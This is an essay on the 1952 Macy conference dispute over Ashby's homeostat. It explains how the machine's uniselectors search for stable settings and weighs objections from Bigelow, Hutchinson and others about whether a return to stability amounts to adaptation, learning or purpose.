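# The 1952 Macy conference dispute over whether Ashby's homeostat learns or has purposes

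## The conference, the participants and the question put to Ashby

On Thursday 20 March 1952, at a small scientific conference in New York, the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented his homeostat, an electrical machine that changes its connections at random until it becomes stable. Ashby thought living things cope with their surroundings in the same way. Late in the discussion, the engineer Julian Bigelow asked him how the machine's "random discovery of an equilibrium" was comparable to learning. Ashby replied that he didn't think it mattered, and that Bigelow's opinion was as good as his own. Malapi-Nelson's doctoral dissertation on the history and philosophy of cybernetics, *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015), quotes this exchange and a good deal of the rest of the session from the published record.

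Bigelow kept questioning Ashby. The zoologists J. Z. Young and G. Evelyn Hutchinson and the engineer Jerome Wiesner also challenged him during the session, though they did not all doubt the same thing.

### What cybernetics claimed

The conference was part of cybernetics, a movement of the 1940s and 1950s whose members held that the same laws of feedback and communication describe animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who named the movement, came to the subject through work on anti-aircraft fire. A shell could take up to twenty seconds to reach its target's height, in which time a fighter plane could fly two miles, so gunners had to aim ahead of the plane. Malapi-Nelson recounts that Wiener proposed a machine to estimate the plane's future position statistically from its earlier ones.

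Historians often date the field from two papers published in 1943, according to Asaro in *An historical essay on cybernetics*. One, by Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, is about purpose in animals and machines. The other, by the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the mathematician Walter Pitts, treats the activity of nerve cells as a logical calculus. The common idea, according to *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, was that organisms and man-made machines both posed a problem of "signals in closed paths". Energy did not matter, because what went round the circuit was information.

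A closed path of this kind is a feedback loop. In negative feedback, a deviation from some state produces an action that reduces the deviation. When a room cools below the temperature set on a thermostat, a switch turns the heater on, and when the room warms up, the switch turns it off. If an electrician wired the switch backwards, so that warmth turned the heater on, every deviation would lead to a larger one, and the feedback would be positive.

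A system is stable if it returns to its resting state after a small disturbance, as a hanging pendulum does but a pencil balanced on its point does not. Stability and negative feedback often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A pendulum comes back to rest without any sensor or switch, while a thermostat that reacts too late can keep a room swinging between too hot and too cold. So someone who knows only that a machine has reached a stable state can't yet tell how it got there, or whether it was in any sense trying to.

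Homeostasis is the physiologist Walter Cannon's word for the way a body keeps its internal conditions, such as its temperature, within the limits that life requires. Ashby named his machine after it and wanted to explain homeostasis "in the larger sense", including the animal's dealings with its environment. He began by explaining that to be "alive", an organism must keep a fairly small number of essential variables within the limits needed for its survival. One can picture each variable as a pointer on a dial. An engineer at a ship's control panel has the same task, keeping a row of needles inside their marks. Ashby concluded that the problem is "uniform between the inanimate and the animate".

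The comparison with the ship makes a good case that the engineer, the animal and the machine face the same kind of problem, but it does not show that they solve it in the same way, since the ship's engineer presumably knows what the controls do. Most of the objections Ashby met that day concerned this difference between sharing a problem and sharing a way of solving it.

### The Macy conferences

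The Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation sponsored ten conferences on these subjects between 1946 and 1953. Frank Fremont-Smith, who organised them for the foundation, regarded them as an experiment in getting scientists from different disciplines to talk to one another. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* of the series lists 21 people in the original core group, including mathematicians, physiologists, psychologists and anthropologists. A few guests joined them each time. The ninth conference, on 20 and 21 March 1952, had nine guests, more than any other. It met at the Beekman Hotel, as did all the others except the last.

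Members interrupted the speakers throughout the conference, and Ashby's session was typical. Its record runs from page 73 to page 108 of the published volume. Before he described his machine, Ashby wanted the group to agree that an animal's environment can be specified rigorously. He proposed to represent it by a mathematical operator, a rule that turns one set of quantities into another. On the third page he asked whether such an operator could have a meaningful and rigorous form if the system was grossly non-linear and contained delays. Bigelow said that in general it could not. Wiesner and Pitts said that it could, and Wiesner added that this was true by definition. Ten pages later the psychologist Heinrich Klüver was still telling Ashby, politely, that he had not quite followed one of his points. Bigelow did not ask his question about learning until page 103.

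The group had discussed some of these questions before. At the first conference, in 1946, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson distinguished learning from learning to learn and asked whether computers could do either. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon presented a machine that solved a maze, and a year later several speakers judged the homeostat against it. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, Donald MacKay suggested at the 1951 meeting that an automaton could make inductive inferences if it used random strategies. The statistician Leonard Savage answered that randomness would only make it less efficient at solving problems. Savage missed the 1952 conference, but Bigelow made the same objection there.

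### The transcript as evidence

The first five conferences left no published proceedings. At the sixth, in 1949, the group made Heinz von Foerster its editor, allegedly so that he could practise his English, and appointed the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber to assist him. All three kept these posts until the series ended. Ashby's session therefore survives as an edited record of the conversation, which the foundation published in 1953. *Cybernetics*, Pias's modern edition of the transactions, reprints it on pages 593 to 619 under the title "Homeostasis".

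An edited record like this is good evidence of what each speaker maintained and roughly who answered whom. It is weaker evidence of exact wording, which can matter a great deal in a quarrel about what "learning" means, and almost no evidence of tone. For example, Bigelow's question to Ashby begins with "Sir", and we can't tell from the printed text whether he was being courteous or exasperated.

The dissertation adds a second layer of selection, because Malapi-Nelson quotes the transcript at length and with page numbers but leaves out some passages, marking the gaps. One gap comes after Bigelow asks in what way the machine does what an animal does in a maze, and the next speaker quoted is Wiesner. A reader of the dissertation therefore cannot conclude that Ashby had no answer.

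Malapi-Nelson also has a thesis to defend. He interprets the objectors as cyberneticians who balked when Ashby showed them what their own doctrine implied, and he suspects that the session helped cause the movement's downfall. The exchanges he quotes are compatible with this interpretation but do not prove it. Bigelow could have accepted that an observer has only behaviour to go on and still denied that the homeostat's behaviour was learning.

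Malapi-Nelson also quotes Ashby's private journal from the time, in which Ashby called the presentation "highly successful". He was pleased that Pitts had backed him on the definition of the environment, and he noted how firmly Bigelow had insisted that random searching has no advantage over systematic searching. Ashby may have overrated his own success, but his note about Bigelow seems more trustworthy, since he had little reason to invent an objection to his own machine.

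### The people in the room

Ashby was director of research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester. He was interested in brains, and the machine was a way to study them. In *Design for a Brain*, published the year of the conference, Ashby (1952) takes it as given that nervous systems produce adaptive behaviour, supposes that they are essentially mechanisms, and tries to show that these two claims are compatible. He came to New York as a guest, gave a second talk, on a chess-playing machine, and never attended another Macy conference.

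Bigelow, Ashby's most persistent critic, had worked closely with Wiener and then gone to Princeton to work on John von Neumann's computer. With two co-authors, he had argued in the 1943 paper on purpose that machines can have purposes in the same sense as animals. When he told Ashby that the homeostat might be a beautiful replica of something, "but heaven only knows what", he was criticizing this machine, not machines in general.

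Wiesner, the other engineer among the critics, had a doctorate in electrical engineering and had worked at the radar laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He later advised the Kennedy administration on science.

Young and Hutchinson both studied animals. Young was a British zoologist and neurophysiologist who had applied research on animal nervous systems to the treatment of injured people after the war. He was drawing on his own research when he said what he took the essence of learning to be. His conference talk, on discrimination and learning in the octopus, comes directly after Ashby's in Pias. Hutchinson, an ecologist at Yale, had belonged to the core group since 1946. He doubted that the machine's random trials resembled invertebrate behavior.

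McCulloch chaired the conference, as he did all ten. He and Pitts wrote the 1943 paper on nerve cells, so at least three of the five people who wrote the two founding papers were present. In the passages that Malapi-Nelson quotes, Bigelow asks whether the homeostat is a learning device as it stands, and Pitts says that it is. This suggests that Pitts was an ally of Ashby's who asked questions, although the American Society for Cybernetics groups him with Bigelow as one of the technically minded regulars who challenged Ashby to explain how the homeostat learns.

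The remaining speakers said less. Henry Quastler, a physician and radiologist at the University of Illinois, tried to get Ashby to concede that organisms have methods besides random search. Klüver welcomed Ashby's attention to the environment, which he thought other models had neglected. Gerhardt von Bonin, a neuroscientist at Illinois, was friendlier still. Near the end, Bateson asked Hutchinson whether the machine's learning was like that of an ecological system.

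Wiener was almost certainly absent. The American Society for Cybernetics states that neither he nor von Neumann attended the eighth conference or any later one. Its attendance notes for the core group are second-hand, based on mentions by later historians, but it is unambiguous about Wiener, and Malapi-Nelson quotes no remark of his from the session. It is less clear whether Rosenblueth attended. No source lists him as absent, but McCulloch opened the conference by regretting that other engagements had kept a number of regulars away. Bigelow is therefore the only author of the paper on purpose who certainly attended and could be asked what it implied for the homeostat.

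It is less clear whether Ashby brought the homeostat itself. Hutchinson compared the searching of an ant with "what we have seen here", which sounds like a demonstration. But moments later he spoke of a fluttering oscillation that Ashby had "first described", which sounds like a talk. A photograph or a film would fit both remarks. Malapi-Nelson writes as though Ashby had the machine with him, but none of the speakers he quotes mentions watching its needles move. Ashby presented the homeostat in some form, and some of his critics may have been judging it from a description.

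### Four questions at once

The speakers tended to treat the homeostat's claims as standing or falling together. There were at least four questions in play, and a person could consistently answer yes to some of them and no to others:

- Does the machine adapt, or does it merely come to rest?
- Does it matter that it searches at random?
- Does it learn?
- Does it have purposes, and if so, are they its own?

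Someone who opens a combination lock by trying numbers blindly has solved a problem by random search. Whether they have also learned anything depends on other facts, such as whether they will open it faster tomorrow. They plainly had a purpose whether or not they learned.

The group argued openly about learning, which Bigelow and Young asked about, and about random search, where Hutchinson and Quastler did most of the questioning. They discussed adaptation indirectly. Ashby asked Hutchinson to agree that when an organism under some vital threat brings itself back to normal physiological conditions, this is "perfectly typical of vital activity". Hutchinson agreed, then objected to how the machine did it. He had conceded something about the result while disputing the method, and neither man said which of the two the word "adaptation" should cover.

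The participants said little about purpose, which is odd given that Bigelow was present. In the quoted exchanges, they came closest to the subject when Ashby told von Bonin that he assumed the brain, rather than his machine, works "entirely for its own end", and von Bonin answered, "Oh surely."

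## How the homeostat finds a stable setting

The homeostat is not a machine that throws dice, although Bigelow's phrase "random discovery of an equilibrium" makes it sound like one. Ashby's part-by-part description in *Design for a Brain* shows where chance comes in. According to Asaro's *Working Models and the Synthetic Method* (2006), Ashby began in 1946 with a set of functions that, when computed repeatedly, end in unchanging values or a repeating sequence, and then looked for a device that would behave in the same way. He built the homeostat mainly out of war-surplus radar units and first showed it in public in 1948, to a society of researchers who recorded the brain's electrical activity.

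### One unit

The homeostat consists of four identical units, each a box with a magnet on top that hangs from a pivot and can swing to either side. The magnet carries a wire, and together they form the unit's needle. The wire dips into a curved trough of water with an electrode at each end. In an article in the Australian magazine Radio Science (1949), Ashby gives the voltages as −2 volts at one end and −15 at the other. The voltage changes gradually along the water, so the wire picks up a different voltage at each position of the needle.

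That voltage controls a triode, a vacuum tube in which a small voltage governs a current. The operator first adjusts a resistor so that the unit puts out no current when the needle is in the centre. When the needle swings away from the centre, the unit puts out a current roughly proportional to the deviation, and the current reverses direction if the needle swings to the other side.

Each unit sends its output to the other three. Each unit's magnet has four coils wound together around it. Three carry the inputs from the other units, and the fourth carries the unit's own output back to it. The push on the magnet is roughly proportional to the sum of the four currents.

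Before a current reaches its coil, it passes through two controls. A polarity switch determines whether the current pushes the needle left or right, and a potentiometer, an adjustable resistor, determines what fraction of the current gets through. A single number between −1 and +1 describes both settings. If unit 3 acts on unit 1 with a strength of +0.5, then when needle 3 swings right, it pushes needle 1 right with half the available force, while at −0.5 the same swing pushes needle 1 left. The machine has sixteen such connections, four into each unit, so there are thirty-two controls to set by hand.

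### The fast loop and the slow loop

When the operator switches the machine on, the movement of each needle changes the currents, which in turn move the needles. This is the fast loop. With some connections, the needles counteract any displacement, so all four settle at the centre and together bring back any needle that someone pushes aside. Other connections make the needles reinforce one another's movements, and they move away from the centre faster and faster.

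With only these parts, the machine would keep the settings its operator gave it, good or bad. The slow loop allows it to change them. A switch on each unit sends the inputs through a uniselector instead of the hand controls. The uniselector has 25 positions, each wired with its own polarities and resistances. When the needle is about 45° from the centre, the unit's output current is large enough to close a relay. While the relay is closed, the uniselector steps to a new position every two or three seconds. When the needle comes back inside the limit, the relay opens and the uniselector stays where it is.

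Ashby considered the pause between steps essential. Without it, the uniselector would move on before a good setting had time to bring the needle back. If the pause were too long, a bad setting would have time to do damage.

The relay closes when its own needle is too far out, whatever the reason, and nothing in its circuit indicates which connection is at fault or which position would be better. It only makes the uniselector exchange one set of connections for another, after which the fast loop either restores the needle or fails to. Di Paolo (2006) calls the slow loop a "secondary feedback", whose sudden changes can take a system from one pattern of behaviour to another.

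### What is random about it

Four uniselectors with 25 positions each allow 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 390,625 settings. Ashby copied the values wired into them from a table of random numbers published by the statisticians R. A. Fisher and F. Yates, and the values stayed fixed after that.

The homeostat is determinate because its current state fixes what happens next. That state consists of eight quantities, the positions of the four needles and the four uniselectors. If someone reset all eight to their values at the start of a run, the run would repeat, apart from small physical errors. Ashby points out that anyone with the equations and the list of wirings could compute the machine's behaviour as accurately as they liked. In the year he first showed the machine, Ashby (1948) noted in *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal* that the ACE, a planned British computer, could imitate it if the operator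 knew the trick.

Although the machine does not run randomly, the order of its trials can still fairly be called random, because a position's place on the uniselector gives no information about whether it will work.

Someone who could see the needles but not the uniselectors would probably disagree that the homeostat is strictly determined, because they would see it behave regularly in one way and then, with nothing in the needles to explain it, regularly in another. Ashby uses this to reconcile the view that organisms are strictly determined, which is right about the whole system, including its hidden parts, with the view that they can change spontaneously, which is right about the parts an observer can see.

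This works for the homeostat, since we can open the box and find the uniselectors. For animals, it depends on whether they contain something similar. Ashby infers that they must, because they change from one regular behavior to another, but he admits that direct evidence was "almost entirely lacking".

### A two-unit example

Ashby also wrote down equations for the needles. A needle's motion depends on its momentum, on the friction of a vane in the water and on the currents in its coils. He assumed that the units were identical and that the forces were proportional to the deviations. If the friction is large enough for momentum not to matter, each needle's speed is a weighted sum of the four deviations:

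dxᵢ/dt = aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + aᵢ₃x₃ + aᵢ₄x₄

Here xᵢ is the deviation of needle i from the centre, and aᵢ₁ is how strongly unit 1 acts on unit i, with aᵢ₂, aᵢ₃ and aᵢ₄ defined likewise for units 2, 3 and 4. In matrix notation the four equations become dx/dt = Ax, where A is the table of all sixteen strengths.

The water thus also acts as a brake. By Ashby's equations, a homeostat with no friction would have no stable setting. His journal shows that he examined the approximation in 1948. He looked for a way to measure the machine's friction and asked how well its actual behaviour corresponded to its settings. He concluded that the two would correspond if there was enough friction.

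Two units are enough to show both loops at work. The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from the machine:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 2x₂

dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂

The rows of A are (−1, 2) and (1, −1). The two −1s are the units' effects on themselves, which pull each needle back towards the centre. The 2 is the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, and the 1 is the effect of unit 1 on unit 2. Since both are positive, two needles that are right of centre push each other farther right.

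The eigenvalues of the matrix, which Ashby calls its latent roots, determine whether the system is stable. Each eigenvalue λ contributes a term proportional to e^(λt) to the needles' motion. The term dies away if the real part of λ is negative and grows without limit if it is positive. A single growing term makes the system unstable. In this example, λ has to satisfy (λ + 1)² = 2, so the eigenvalues are about +0.41 and −2.41. Because one is positive, the needles move farther and farther from equilibrium.

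Suppose someone nudges needle 1 by one degree. It falls back slightly at first, but then the growing term dominates and the deviation doubles about every 1.7 units of time. Needle 1 reaches the 45° limit after about 11 units of time. Needle 2 is then only at about 32°, so unit 1's relay closes and unit 2's does not.

Unit 1's uniselector controls the effect of unit 2 on unit 1, so a step can change the 2. If the new position replaces it with −2, λ must satisfy (λ + 1)² = −2, and the eigenvalues are −1 ± 1.41i. The imaginary part makes the needles swing back and forth, and the negative real part makes the swings die out. Needle 1 swings through the centre to about 15° on the other side and comes back. After one full cycle, which takes about 4.4 units of time, the deviations are down to about one per cent of their starting size. The relay opened well before then, so the uniselector stays in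 its new position.

A reversal of sign was not the only cure. Any number below 1 in place of the 2 would have made the pair stable, so +0.5 would have been good enough. With +1.5 the needle would have stayed outside the limit and the uniselector would have stepped again. (The real machine's strengths lie between −1 and +1, so it couldn't have had a 2. But if we halve all four numbers they fit, and the needles do the same things at half the speed.)

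Strengthening a connection can make a system stable. In a two-variable example in Ashby's appendix, the two parts run away when one acts on the other with strength 1 (the eigenvalues are +0.414 and −2.414), but they settle when it acts with strength 2. Whether a connection is right depends on all the others, so no one can correct a runaway by inspecting the connections one at a time.

### What happened when the operator reversed a connection

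Ashby ran nearly the same experiment on two real units, using pens to trace the movement of each needle. Hand controls set the effect of unit 1 on unit 2, and unit 1's uniselector set the effect of unit 2 on unit 1. The pair was stable at first, and a needle came back when the operator pushed it aside. The operator then reversed the hand-set connection. The needles moved outward until they crossed their limits, unit 1's uniselector stepped once, and the new position happened to make the pair stable again. When the operator reversed the connection a second time, the uniselector took three steps to reach a stable position.

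The tracings also show how the machine recovered. Before the first reversal, a push on needle 2 moved needle 1 in the same direction, and afterwards it moved needle 1 in the opposite direction. The operator had reversed one half of the circuit and the uniselector had reversed the other, so the two changes cancelled out. In terms of the worked example, the operator turned a −1 into a 1, and the uniselector then turned the 2 into a −2.

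Ashby also ran a single unit that acted only on itself. Its equation is dx/dt = ax, which is stable whenever a is negative. After the first reversal, the uniselector reached a negative value at once. After the second, it went through three unstable positions before reaching a fourth that was stable.

Ashby calls the single-unit tracing typical, but he doesn't say alongside it how many runs he made. The tracings are good evidence that the machine can recover from a reversed connection, but they give little indication of how long recovery usually takes.

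Ashby reports that the machine could cope with more than reversed connections, and that it found a new stable setting every time his colleagues tried to confuse it in other ways. He lists these in Radio Science. His colleagues reversed the voltage across a trough, turned a magnet round, and put bars across the troughs so that the needles could swing only to one side. They also joined two needles with a light glass fibre, so that the needles had to move together.

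Ashby prints a tracing of the test with the glass fibre. Three units were stable until the operator joined two of their needles with the fibre, which made the machine unstable. The uniselectors stepped until it became stable again. When the operator gently lifted the fibre away, the machine became unstable once more, because the new setting was stable only with the fibre in place.

Ashby remarks that this kind of adjustment may surprise a casual observer but is inevitable, and given the design he is right. The relay closes when a needle is out of limits, whether the cause is a reversed wire, a glass fibre or anything else. Because the relay does not distinguish between causes, the machine tries new settings blindly, but it can also cope with changes that its designer did not foresee.

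### Ultrastability

A system is ultrastable if it keeps changing its own settings until it reaches a stable one. Ashby's formal definition requires the system to be "absolute", which means that its present state determines what it does next. The system must also contain so many step-functions that one can ignore the limit on their number.

A step-function is a quantity that stays constant except when it jumps to a new value. The position of a uniselector is one example. The jumps occur at critical states, which in the homeostat lie at about 45° on either side of each needle's centre. Ashby calls the remaining quantities, here the needle positions, the main variables. As long as no step-function jumps, the main variables have one fixed "field", the set of paths they would follow from every possible starting point. A jump gives them a different field.

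If the present field leads the needles to a critical state, a uniselector steps and replaces that field with another. Otherwise the field remains. The principle of ultrastability follows almost directly from this. Ashby describes the process as selection, which is fair as long as the word isn't taken to mean that the machine compares two fields and chooses the better one. He likens it to natural selection, in which the successful replace the unsuccessful simply because the dead cannot breed.

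When the critical states surround a region, as the 45° limits surround the centre, the system should end up with a field that is stable inside that region, though Ashby admits that this is not strictly true. The needles may happen to lie on one of the few paths that stay within the limits, in a field where almost any other displacement would send them out. If nothing disturbed it, the homeostat could keep such a setting indefinitely. Ashby's remedy is to knock the needles at random. A knock is likely to push them over the limit if the setting is poor and unlikely to do so if it is good, so over time the knocks replace poor settings with ones whose resting point is near the centre.

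The definition is also looser than it looks. Ashby says that a single unit is still ultrastable, although it has only 25 positions, too few to treat as unlimited. The definition ensures only that a setting that drives the needles out of limits will not last. It sets no limit on how long the homeostat may take to find a better one.

Ashby compares the homeostat with an automatic pilot to show how an ultrastable system differs from a merely stable one. An automatic pilot keeps an aeroplane level by working the ailerons, the hinged surfaces on the wings that make it roll. If a mechanic connects the ailerons the wrong way round, the automatic pilot makes every small roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first. But once the deviation grew large enough, its uniselectors would start to step, and at the first suitable position it would bring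 the plane back to level and then correct later disturbances normally.

Ashby concludes that one could safely connect an ultrastable pilot to the ailerons at random. This is optimistic, because the plane has to survive any unstable settings the pilot tries before finding a stable one. His point about design is stronger. To make an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables stable, someone has to adjust at least a thousand quantities correctly. An ultrastable system of that size needs only about six items in its specification, because one rule covers all the step-functions and their limits.

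### Organism and environment

To make the homeostat a model of an animal, Ashby let some of its four units stand for the organism and the others for its environment. In the arrangement he describes in Radio Science, two units on hand controls represent the environment, and two on their uniselectors represent the nervous system. The environment acts on the nervous system in a fixed way, and the nervous system's connections change until the four units together are stable. If the operator then alters the hand controls, the animal is in effect in a new environment, and the uniselectors start to step again.

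Each needle represents one of the animal's essential variables, though it was Ashby and not the machine who put the limits where they are.

Ashby interprets the two-unit run in the same way, with unit 1 as the organism and the operator who reverses the connection as an experimenter who changes the conditions. He compares the reversal to moving a rat from a maze with food down the right fork to one with food down the left. Unit 1 has to reverse its response, just as the rat has to reverse its turn.

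In a run with three units, Ashby connected them in a ring, so that unit 1 acted on unit 2, unit 2 on unit 3, and unit 3 on unit 1. A uniselector controlled only the link from 1 to 2. The operator reversed the link from 2 to 3, which made the ring unstable. The uniselector stepped until the ring was stable again, and the tracing shows that the link from 1 to 2 had also reversed. The uniselector had no direct connection to the link the operator had changed. The effects of the change reached it only through the ring, much as a change in the world reaches an animal only through its effects on the animal.

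Although the units are all built alike, the organism is whatever the uniselectors control, and the environment is whatever stays fixed until the operator changes it. An operator can turn part of the environment into part of the organism by flipping the switches on a hand-controlled unit. Ashby draws the line just as freely in animals. When a monkey pulls a lever to get food out of a box, he counts its spinal cord, muscles and bones, along with the lever and the box, as environment to its cerebral cortex.

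In the two-unit run, "the organism adapted to its environment" and "the circuit became stable again" describe the same movements of the same two needles. The first description adds information only if unit 1 has some property, besides the name Ashby gave it, that makes it an organism.

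## Does a return to stability count as adaptation?

Ashby could say that a circuit adapts because he had defined adaptation as keeping certain quantities within limits. His argument has four steps:

- An organism lives only as long as its essential variables stay within limits.
- Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them there.
- The homeostat's behaviour keeps its needles within limits.
- Therefore the homeostat adapts.

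The conclusion follows only if the needles are essential variables. Ashby's comparison with the ship's engineer suits a ship because its boiler may burst if the pressure gets too high. It is harder to say how the homeostat would be harmed if its needles went out of range.

Ashby defends the definition in *Design for a Brain* with examples from physiology. When an animal's blood glucose falls below about 0.07 per cent, its adrenal glands secrete adrenaline, which makes the liver release more glucose, and its appetite grows. When blood glucose rises too high, insulin makes the liver take some back, the muscles and skin absorb some, and above 0.18 per cent the kidneys excrete some. Ashby calls all five activities adaptive because each helps keep the animal alive.

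Ashby applies the same test to learned behaviour. A kitten that meets a fire for the first time may paw at it, stalk it or walk into it. An experienced cat sits where its skin gets neither too hot nor too cold, and moves when the fire burns higher or lower. Ashby calls the cat's behaviour adapted before he asks what has changed in its brain.

Ashby rejected the suggestion that behaviour is adaptive if the animal "responds correctly to a stimulus", because "correctly" could only mean what the experimenter thought the animal ought to do. The great attraction of his own definition is that it relies on limits, such as those on blood glucose, that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

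Ashby had already connected adaptation with stability in a 1940 paper, "Adaptiveness and Equilibrium". As Malapi-Nelson recounts it, the argument starts with a cube lying on one face, a ball on a flat surface and a cone standing on its tip. A slightly tilted cube falls back, so it is stable, while the ball rolls and the cone topples. Ashby argued that whatever persists through small everyday disturbances must be in stable equilibrium, because unstable systems destroy themselves. Animals persist, so vast numbers of their variables must be stable. He admitted that this might sound dogmatic but saw no way around it.

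Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that whatever adapts must be stable. To conclude that the homeostat adapts, Ashby needed the converse, that whatever is stable in the right way adapts, and the cube is a reason not to assume this. He was willing to make that claim in his journal. In a summary from November 1942, listed in the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive, he equated adapted behaviour with the behaviour of "any system" around a certain kind of equilibrium.

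### The environment as an operator

Whether an action keeps an animal within its limits depends on the animal's surroundings. Sweating cools the body only if the air can take up more moisture. Ashby told the meeting that nobody could have a proper theory of the brain without a proper theory of the environment, and that without an environment "right" and "wrong" had no meaning.

For this reason he represented the environment as an operator, E, which turns what the animal does into what happens to it. The brain's task was to become the inverse operator, E⁻¹, which turns the effect the animal needs into the action that will produce it.

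*Design for a Brain* gives the example of a student looking down a microscope at a specimen that appears too far to the right. To centre it, the student has to push the slide still farther right, because the microscope reverses the image. If the microscope also magnifies a hundred times, E multiplies every movement of the slide by −100, and E⁻¹ divides by −100. To move the image 5 millimetres to the left, the student must move the slide 0.05 millimetres to the right. Beginners are clumsy at this for a few days, until they have in effect acquired E⁻¹.

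Ashby said that an organism dies if E⁻¹ does not exist, and that if it does exist, the animal may find several solutions. Strictly, an operator has at most one inverse, so he must have used E⁻¹ more loosely to mean any rule that produces the effect the animal needs. There can be many such rules. For example, if the effect is the sum of two actions, y = x₁ + x₂, any pair of actions that adds up to 5 produces an effect of 5.

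The homeostat has to do even less than this. It only has to stop its needles from running away, rather than produce a particular effect, and in the example with two units any strength below 1 was enough. Ashby had written in his journal in 1942 that there is usually "no such thing as the right solution", and that any organisation would do if it put the equilibrium where it was wanted. E⁻¹ therefore describes an ideal for brains rather than what the machine finds.

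Bigelow denied that E could in general be rigorous if the system was non-linear and had delays, but Wiesner and Pitts disagreed. Ashby noted Pitts's reason in his journal, which was that if E is a physical mechanism, its existence ensures that it is well defined. This is a good argument about E, because any environment does something definite in response to what an animal does, whether or not anyone can write down the rule.

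But the argument does not carry over to E⁻¹. Suppose that what happens to an animal now is the reverse of what it did two seconds ago:

y(t) = −x(t − 2)

E is rigorous here. Solving for the action gives x(t) = −y(t + 2), so the animal has to know now what effect it will need in two seconds. Bigelow would have recognised this difficulty, because he had worked with Wiener on the anti-aircraft predictor. Non-linearity causes a different problem. If y = x², no action produces a negative effect, and two different actions produce each positive effect.

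Malapi-Nelson quotes no reasons for Bigelow's denial. If Bigelow meant that there is no guarantee of an inverse an animal could use, he was right. But Ashby asked about E, and the denial is less convincing as an answer to that question. Pitts and Wiesner had the stronger argument there. The dispute matters little for the homeostat, because it never calculates an inverse. It does need an environment that keeps to one rule long enough for the search to finish.

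### Solving everything at once

The next disagreement matters more for Ashby's theory. In some environments everything affects everything else, while others divide into independent parts. Ashby told the meeting that an intermediate kind, whose parts were "temporarily separable, and yet by no means permanently separable", was common and important. Bigelow replied that our environment is not like that "in very many ways", and that Ashby was describing something that "does not exist in the real world".

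Klüver then asked what Ashby had meant by saying that constancies could act as barriers. Ashby explained that a variable that often stays constant cuts a system into pieces. While it stays constant, changes on one side cannot reach the other, and when it changes again, the pieces rejoin. He had worked this out in his journal by July 1942, when he concluded that the variables at the join between two parts must be almost constant for the parts to be almost separate.

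The body seems to offer an example, although Ashby does not use it for this purpose. A fall in blood glucose and a chill both make the adrenal glands secrete adrenaline. While the animal is warm, its glucose control can work almost independently of its temperature control, but in the cold the two affect each other.

Ashby needed such environments because trial and error would otherwise take too long. Suppose an animal has to get twenty things right, and each trial has an even chance of getting any one of them right. If all twenty have to come right in the same trial, the animal will need 2²⁰ (1,048,576) trials on average. At three seconds a trial, roughly the pace of the homeostat, this takes about 36 days. If the animal can deal with one thing at a time and keep each success, it needs an average of two trials for each, or forty in all, which take two minutes. Ashby stated the general result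 in his journal in December 1952, writing that with serial adaptation "time falls to its logarithm".

An animal can keep a successful response only if later trials don't upset it. In the homeostat they often will, because every unit acts on every other, so a needle that has settled can be displaced when another unit's uniselector steps. This hardly matters with four units, but it would be ruinous with as many variables as a brain has. Ashby knew this, and the preface to *Design for a Brain* announces three chapters on the inadequacy of ultrastability in systems that lack "part-functions", variables that stay constant some of the time and change the rest.

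Malapi-Nelson suggests that Bigelow may have misunderstood Ashby, who had said clearly that the parts were not permanently separable. That is possible, but Bigelow may also have meant that real environments do not separate into independent parts even temporarily, or not often enough. If so, he had found a weak point, because a large brain that worked on Ashby's principle in such a world would never finish adapting. Neither man, in the passages Malapi-Nelson quotes, offers evidence about how often such separation occurs. The example of adrenaline shows that Bigelow's stronger statement, that there is no such thing, goes too far.

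### What the machine was a replica of

About ten pages later in the transcript, Bigelow made his joke about the "beautiful replica", which raised a fair question. Shannon's maze-solving machine obviously imitated a mouse in a maze, but the homeostat, four boxes with magnets on top, didn't resemble any animal. Ashby therefore had to say which parts of the machine corresponded to which parts of a living thing.

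He did so two pages later. The central position of each magnet, he said, "counts arbitrarily" as the optimum, and 45° on either side is the "lethal" state that the brain must avoid. If someone displaces the needles, they fluctuate and return to the centre, which corresponds to the behaviour of an adapted organism. The machine thus reproduces a pattern of behaviour that Ashby thought all adapting organisms share, rather than any particular organism.

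*Design for a Brain* makes a bolder claim that, if true, would have answered Bigelow completely. Ashby complains that other theorists leave open whether a different theory might fit the facts equally well. He sets out to deduce what properties the nervous system *must* have, and concludes that any system that adapts must contain many step-functions, which are variables that change in sudden jumps. The uniselectors supply these in the homeostat. In that case, the homeostat would replicate something found in every brain that adapts.

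Ashby's journal suggests that he soon changed his mind. A summary from early July 1952, less than four months after the conference, reads, "Ultrastability does not need step-functions!" Another, from early October, is headed "Adaptation without step-functions". Without the claim that step-functions are necessary, the homeostat shows that a machine of this kind can restore itself to stability, but not that any animal contains one, so Bigelow's question was still open.

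Hutchinson, a zoologist, raised the same doubt. He asked whether Ashby thought the random searching movements of a lower animal were comparable to the uniselector. Ashby said yes. Hutchinson answered that nothing in the setup clearly suggested that invertebrates behave this way, and Bigelow agreed. Hutchinson's example was an ant looking for sugar cubes dropped on a table.

The ant and the homeostat seem to search in different senses. The ant searches by moving around, while its nervous system, as far as anyone can see, works in the same way throughout. In Ashby's terms, this looks like a change in its main variables. The homeostat searches by changing its step-functions, the rules that govern how its needles move.

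Ashby could have replied that the answer depends on what we count as a rule. A contributor to Closed Loop, a periodical on control theory, gives the bacterium E. coli as the standard case of an organism that adjusts by random change. It swims, tumbles, and sets off again in a random direction. Swimming may carry it away from food before a tumble and towards food afterwards, so a tumble can reverse the effect of the same action, as a step of the uniselector can. One could describe an ant's turns in this way too, but only watching ants would show whether the description fits.

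Hutchinson also complained of a "fluttering oscillation" in the machine that he did not see in organisms, and asked whether it was inherent in the system. Ashby answered that some sort of random trial was necessary, and that biologists had described it in organisms from the single-celled *Paramecium* upwards. When Quastler suggested that organisms had other methods as well, Ashby said he knew of none.

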